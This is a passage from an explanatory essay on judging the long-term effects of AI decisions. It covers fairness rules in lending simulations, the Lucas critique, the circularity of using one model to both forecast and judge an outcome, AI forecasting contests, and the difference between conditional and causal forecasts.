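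The researchers applied this to about 300,000 credit scores of black and white American borrowers from 2003. Demographic parity led the bank to lend to so many black applicants with a low chance of repaying that the group's average score fell. Neither of the other two rules did this. When a default cost the bank ten times its profit on a repaid loan, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the three rules lowered the group's average.

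These findings depend on assumptions about what a loan does to a borrower. If a default removed only 75 points, lending would raise scores on average for anyone more than 50% likely to repay, and demographic parity would look less harmful. The simulation also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal does no damage. Liu and colleagues add that fairness rules do better if the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, because without those rules it would lend them too little.

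Liu and colleagues also suggest that a bank could choose its rule by maximising the disadvantaged group's predicted improvement, within a limit on lost profit. This would avoid the harm from demographic parity if the predictions were right. But the bank would then be optimising against the outcome model, and Liu and colleagues leave the effect of errors in that model to future work.

Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, extended the lending simulation to 100 steps. The equality of opportunity rule widened the gap in credit scores between the groups, but it also gave the disadvantaged group many more loans. Whether the rule helped therefore depends on if the scoring function measures credit scores or access to credit.

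Srinivasan also found that a rule can be fair at every step but not over the whole period. For example, suppose a bank lends to 50% of creditworthy applicants from each of two groups in the first year and 90% in the second year. If one group has 10 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 90 in the second, 86 of its 100 get loans. If the other group has 90 and then 10, only 54 do.

#### A fairer rule that also helps the lender

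Changes in the population can also favour fairness. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study lending rules that minimise

(1−λ)·(lender's loss) + λ·(unfairness)

On today's applicants, a larger fairness weight λ reduces unfairness at the lender's expense. The researchers instead compare each rule on the population it would create. In one version, unfairness is the harm to the worse-off group, so accepting fewer people never makes the lender fairer.

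They prove that, in this version, rules with very small fairness weights can be worse for both sides than a fairer rule. This happens if accepting disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them in a state that costs the lender less than if it had rejected them. The lender then loses a little on the first loan but later deals with better customers. Simulations with American credit scores also produced this result when the lender's loss counted only the loans it made.

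A lender's loss can also fall when borrowers become worse off. Suppose the loss is the share of its decisions that are wrong, including refusals of people who would have repaid. Rejecting applicants with a 50% chance of repaying is wrong half the time. If earlier defaults reduce their chance to 10%, rejecting them is wrong 10% of the time, so the loss falls. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn that a lower loss for the lender does not mean that borrowers are better off.

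### When people respond to the policy

In these lending simulations, people's scores change but the way they make decisions does not. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* describes a simulation in which people may stop applying for loans after unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. Without a fairness rule, lending appeared to become fairer over time only because disadvantaged applicants had dropped out.

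The economist Robert Lucas raised a more general form of this problem in 1976. Economists were using statistical relationships from past data to simulate new policies. Lucas argued that these relationships depend on how people make decisions, and people decide differently when the policy changes. A standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In an invented economy, let

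unemployment (%) = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected, and in the past people always expected 2%. An economist who looks only at inflation and unemployment will find that the equation unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation fits the past data perfectly. If the government now plans 6% inflation every year, a simulator with this equation will predict 3% unemployment indefinitely. The forecast may be right for the first year. But once workers and firms expect 6% inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, unemployment will return to 5%, and inflation will stay high.

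An uncertainty penalty may miss this error, as it could in the small fishery. The records may include several years of 6% inflation, all unexpected, and the model would fit those years perfectly. The records lack only years when people *expected* 6% inflation, and they don't include expectations.

Lucas concluded that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can compare policies. Economists disagree about how much people usually change their behaviour in response to a new policy, but the effect is likely to matter for an AI system that advises many people. If a popular shopping assistant favours products with a certain label, manufacturers will have a reason to put the label on more products. A simulator that learned from purchases made before the assistant existed has no examples of manufacturers responding to it.

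*Performative Prediction* (2023) surveys the wider problem of predictions that change what they predict, and treats the delayed effects of lending as one case. Developers can include people's reactions in a simulator, for instance by having language models play borrowers or manufacturers who can change their behaviour when they hear about a new policy. The result depends on how well the language models predict real reactions.

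### One AI as forecaster and judge

Evaluation becomes circular when the same AI predicts an outcome and judges it. Suppose a language model has wrongly learned that a certain diet lowers blood pressure. If an assistant recommends the diet to a patient, the model will predict that the patient's blood pressure will fall and then rate the recommendation as good. That rating isn't independent evidence for the diet, because it comes from the same error as the prediction.

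If two independent checks each miss 10% of bad recommendations, only 1% get past both. But 10% still get through if one model performs both checks and makes the same mistakes each time. Using a different model as the judge may help a little, but language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

People who judge simulated outcomes can correct a bad scoring function, but they can correct a wrong forecast only if they have information that the simulator lacks. If a simulator wrongly predicts that a diet will lower blood pressure, judges without that information will reasonably approve of the diet, and an assistant trained on their judgments will learn to recommend it.

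Llama-3.1-70B had both roles in the training for hindsight simulation. The published results are not circular, though, because the researchers calculated true utility from the product table and tested the chatbots on people. They also compared Llama's judgments with people's in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each, and Llama chose the same shop as the majority every time. With so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%. The comparison tested only which shop Llama preferred, not how accurate its forecasts were.

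To avoid this circularity, evaluators need evidence about outcomes that doesn't come from an AI model. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes one way to use such evidence in lending. A bank records applicants' long-run outcomes, such as their savings, after its existing system makes decisions about them. The method uses these records to train a new system whose delayed effects are fair with high probability.

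This guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the bank collected the data, so the evidence is weakest for the slowest effects. If an outcome takes five years to observe, the newest usable records come from decisions made at least five years earlier, under economic conditions that may no longer apply.

### Forecasting events and predicting effects

Forecasting contests also provide outside evidence, because forecasters commit to their probabilities before anyone knows the answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI systems with professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals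 had led by 20 points.

The tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals, who also took the top four places in the individual ranking. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, on a second benchmark, AI has probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

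Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. Good Judgment has an interest here because it supplies human forecasts to clients, but the limitation is real. The summer results are good evidence that AI can predict events over a few months, but little evidence about whether it can predict them decades ahead.

A simulator also has to make causal forecasts, which people need when they judge an action in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes these from plain and conditional forecasts. A plain forecast gives the probability that an event will happen, and a conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. A causal forecast estimates how the probability of one event would change if someone *made* the other happen.

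Conditional and causal forecasts can differ widely. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of being in recession at its next election. In a recession, the opposition wins 80% of the time, and the economy is still bad a year later 70% of the time. Without a recession, the opposition wins 40% of the time, and the economy is bad a year later 20% of the time. The winner has no effect on the economy.

A perfect conditional forecaster will put the chance of a bad economy at 53% if the opposition wins and about 33% if the government wins. Both numbers are correct, but a voter who took them as the effects of voting would wrongly blame the opposition. To get the effect of an action a on an outcome y, the forecaster has to hold the earlier conditions z fixed:

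P(y if we do a) = Σ P(z)·P(y | a, z)

In this example z is whether there is a recession at the time of the election, and the formula gives 45% whoever wins. The formula works only if z includes every important factor that influences both the action and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a human forecaster to consider but take an AI little compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something like this, though no study has measured how well it works.

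In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year before the article, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on plain ones. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Because Freeciv is a game, a good result would not show that AI can predict how real people would respond to an untried policy.

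Researchers would have to wait decades to check long-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's ideal alternative is to remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI and ask it to forecast them. For example, an AI that knew nothing after 1975 could forecast the next 25 years, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately. But history happened only once, so this would test how well the AI predicts what did happen, not what a different policy would have caused.
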